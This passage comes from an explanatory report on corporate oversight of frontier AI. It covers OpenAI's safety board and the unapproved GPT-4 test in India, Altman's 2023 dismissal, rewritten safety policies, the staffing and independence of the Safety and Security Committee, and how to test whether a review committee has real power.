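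That confirmation establishes which model Microsoft used, but not whether anyone had approved the test. The evidence that nobody had approved it comes mainly from former OpenAI staff. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's preparations for artificial general intelligence, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The trial was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes Campbell's account of the test.

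OpenAI responded to Kokotajlo and other critics with a general defence of its safety record. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, which would mean someone at OpenAI knew of the plan. Yet Altman did not mention the test at a meeting of OpenAI's directors, and one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards.

The safety board depended on Microsoft to submit the model for review, because Microsoft ran Bing and could start a test by itself. OpenAI might have stopped Microsoft from doing so by withholding each new model until the board approved its use, if its contract with Microsoft allowed that. Control Room now applies a similar rule to research jobs inside OpenAI.

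If Kokotajlo is right, the board's inaction afterwards did more lasting damage than the missed review, because teams learn that a review is optional when another team skips it and nothing happens. The board could still have asked Microsoft to suspend the test until it had examined the model.

By late November 2022, more than two months before Bing's chatbot launched in the West, testers were complaining about it on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, according to Futurism. Fortune (2023) also noted that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot's strange behavior months before a New York Times columnist made it famous. These complaints showed that the public was already using the product, though not which model Microsoft was using, so a journalist could have asked when the safety board approved it. An approval dated after the first complaint would have shown that the review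 came too late.

A director can ask for the same record. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a claim by Ronan Farrow, a New Yorker reporter, about another event in late 2022. According to Farrow, Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model, but when Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents, she found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

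### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days.

The directors' distrust of Altman had built up over time. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, that the New Yorker called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Altman had also berated Toner for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company, according to Fortune (2024).

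The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overturned its decision. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. If the signatories had left, the company would have kept about a tenth of its staff. Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter. Investors pressed for Altman's return too, although they had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

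Employees had money at stake as well as loyalty to Altman. When Kokotajlo left in 2024, his shares were worth about US$1.7 million, most of what he owned, and a collapse of the company could have wiped out holdings like his. Many employees may also have believed that the directors were wrong. The board had published no example of what Altman had concealed, so staff had little evidence to weigh against their own experience of him.

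Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became the board's chair.

The crisis shows that a board can have undisputed legal authority and still be unable to use it. But some decisions would meet less resistance than others. Dismissing a chief executive threatens the whole company, while delaying one model by a month has little effect on most employees. Kolter's testimony that managers accepted the SSC's two formal delays is consistent with this difference. Resistance would be more likely if the SSC held back a flagship model for a year, or if the Foundation tried to replace OpenAI Group's directors.

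A board can prepare for that pressure before it announces a drastic decision by writing reasons it can publish, choosing someone to run the company in the meantime and finding out which senior staff would stay. Preparing risks a leak, and the board might still lose, but staff would at least have the board's evidence before deciding whom to support.

Outsiders could easily see that OpenAI's board had lost when the directors reinstated Sam Altman without publishing any new evidence in his favour and most of those who had opposed him left. They could have seen the board's weakness even earlier, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computing power and had the money to hire its staff.

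### Safety policies that companies rewrite

A committee that enforces a company's safety policy loses some of its power when the company weakens the policy, even if the committee's charter doesn't change.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on risk reports and published safety plans.

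The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals continue, the public may face the same danger from a less careful company. Changing a pledge openly is also more honest than keeping one that the company expects to break.

But in a close race, this kind of rule may never lead anyone to pause. Suppose three developers are within two months of each other, and each has promised to pause only if it is six months ahead. None will pause, even if all three consider their next models unsafe and each would stop if the others did. A law binding all three would remove this problem, which is one reason for the government veto that Anthropic's chief executive has supported.

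The change also makes a reviewer's work harder. Under the old pledge, a reviewer had to judge whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate. Now the reviewer must also estimate how far ahead the company is, which depends on rivals' unreleased models. Managers usually know more about those rivals than a part-time director, and they have a commercial reason to see the race as close.

OpenAI kept its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and wrote the narrower Frontier Governance Framework alongside it. Not For Private Gain lists several differences between the two besides the Safety Advisory Group's reduced role.

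| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reaches Critical | OpenAI stops further development | Omits this commitment |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI can answer that the second document adds a legal duty without removing any promise in the first. The company has also continued to act on the older framework, as when it paused some work on Astra in August. The critics' concern remains that SB 53 penalises breaches of only the narrower framework.

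Weak company safety policies are partly the result of a flaw in the law. If a company can be fined for breaking its own safety policy, its lawyers have a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the policy. Legislators could reduce that incentive by setting minimum content for the policy, including which systems it covers and who must approve a release.

A policy can also weaken through neglect. OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but 17 months after the last update it had promised a revision and not delivered one. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI with recognising the problem, but argues that a safety standard should exist before the incident it is meant to prevent.

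Changes to a company's stated purpose affect oversight less directly. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's mission statements over time and quoted the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who said that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses its mission online. The memorandum with California also gives the attorney general a firmer basis for action than a mission statement would, because it expressly names safety and security.

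Anyone can detect a rewritten policy by comparing dated copies. The new version might change what OpenAI "will" do to what it "may" do, or cover fewer systems than the old one. To preserve its committee's power, a company could require the committee's consent to any change that loosens the policy, and publish the vote.

### The SSC's time, staff and independence

The SSC can require OpenAI to delay a release, but its members are part-time directors with other work. If five members each gave the committee ten hours a month, their combined 50 hours would be less than a third of one full-time employee's time. In that time they would have to oversee a company that trains several models at once and produces long technical reports on each.

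Staff could do much of the reading and questioning for them. As Not For Private Gain noted, the Foundation has announced no such staff, although it has hired people to make grants and run its operations. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the main appointments of March 2026 included heads of life sciences, AI resilience and civil society work, a chief financial officer and a director of operations. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion that year and was still looking for an executive director.

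Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is a fair description of who does the research, but Not For Private Gain objects that it leaves out the Foundation's duty to check the company's work.

The SSC has no announced staff, but OpenAI Group may have lent it employees under its duty to support the Foundation. The agreement that governs this support is not public. Borrowed employees would have a conflict of interest, because they would be checking the decisions of managers who might later set their pay.

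The quality of the information the SSC receives depends on OpenAI's own safety teams, and accounts of their condition differ. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) covers that report and OpenAI's denial. The company said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate areas now lead the work. Constantin worries that no single team has the whole picture. If so, someone has to combine the findings before the SSC sees them.

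Independence is a separate problem. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain complained that none had been named, but on 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He still advises the government but will recuse himself in that role from model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

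OpenAI Report Card, a critical website that graded the company a year after the restructuring, says the appointment met the minimum requirement but not its intent. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. In a simple-majority vote of all 11 on whether to enforce an SSC decision against the company, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four of those nine.

Some directors also run or hold shares in companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large OpenAI customers. According to OpenAI Report Card, D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named as an SSC member in 2024, holds shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A customer or supplier can lose from a long delay, so the public has reason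 to ask which directors stepped aside from which decisions, although these interests don't show that any director has put money before safety.

The company's first annual report on its mission could answer some of these questions. Under the agreements, it was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and it is unclear whether it has since. The campaigners want OpenAI to include specific figures for the SSC's funding and staff, so that readers can track them from year to year, and to disclose when the committee learned of each safety incident.

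Outside evaluators could make up for part of the shortage. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations OpenAI signed agreements with in November, is sending a team of six for four months. This provides 24 person-months of expert work, far more than five part-time directors could do in that time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

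Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than those of the earlier METR and Redwood pilot, whose evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The reports would help the SSC most if Apollo also briefed its members directly.

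### Whether committees paralyse an organisation

Some critics think organisations have too many committees with too much power to refuse. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* examines a consulting firm's advice that companies set up at least seven kinds of oversight structure for AI, including a governance committee, an ethics board, technology assessments and reviews after launch. It argues that having so many bodies slows decisions, makes it unclear who is responsible and produces paperwork instead of judgment.

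If a project needs approval from four bodies in turn, each meeting once a month, and it reaches each one at a random point in the month, it waits an average of two months for meetings alone. If the bodies meet quarterly, the average wait is six months. If four bodies that meet monthly all reviewed the project at the same time, the average wait for the last meeting would be about 24 days.

Each additional body with a veto makes refusal more likely. If seven bodies each independently approve a sound project 90% of the time, all seven approve it only 48% of the time.

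Adding reviewers doesn't always make reviews better either. The essay argues that members of each committee assume that someone else has looked closely. Suppose one careful reviewer catches a dangerous flaw half the time. Seven equally careful reviewers working independently would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if each relaxes because six others are looking, and catches the flaw only 10% of the time, all seven miss it 48% of the time, which is barely better than the 50% for one careful reviewer.

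The essay argues from one unnamed firm's advice and does not measure delays at real companies. OpenAI's history offers little support for its argument. Kokotajlo said the company's safety procedures, including the joint board with Microsoft, rarely seemed to slow anything down. The objection is probably strongest for ordinary businesses that use AI for many minor tasks, and weakest for the few companies that build the most capable models. The essay accepts that healthcare and financial companies may want some deliberate friction, and recommends matching the effort to the setting.

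A threshold sets in advance which cases must go to a committee and leaves the rest to managers. Examples are the capability levels in the Preparedness Framework and the US government's high-impact category.

If a company proposes 200 uses of AI a year and its committee meets for two hours a month, the committee has about seven minutes to review each proposal. It would have nearly two and a half hours for each if it reviewed only the ten riskiest. A named manager can approve each of the other 190, so that someone is clearly responsible if it goes wrong.

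Thresholds give a lot of power to whoever classifies the cases. A manager with a launch date has a reason to classify a risky project as routine so that the committee never sees it. The committee can check for this by reviewing a random sample of the cases classified as routine. If 19 out of 190 such cases should have gone to the committee, a sample of 20 has about an 89% chance of including at least one. The company can also let any employee refer a case to the committee, and require a new classification when a system gains users or functions.

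The safety board needed a way to keep Microsoft from starting the test in India without the board's approval. A threshold would not have fixed this, because an unreleased model more capable than any on the market would have crossed any sensible threshold.

### Checks on a committee's power

Outsiders can ask a few questions to find out whether a committee's power works in practice:

- **When did the committee approve the system, and when did people first use it?** The company should be able to produce a dated record of approval that is earlier than the first use.
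- **What has the committee stopped that managers wanted?** A refusal that cost the company money is better evidence than a delay that nobody minded.
- **What happened the last time someone ignored it?** If the answer is nothing, people have little reason to ask for its approval next time.
- **Who can weaken its rules?** Managers should need the consent of the committee or an outside body, and the public should be able to compare the old and new versions.
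- **How do its members learn of a problem?** They need their own staff, or direct contact with evaluators and employees, as well as briefings from managers.
- **What became of members who objected?** If they lost their seats soon afterwards, their successors may hesitate to object.
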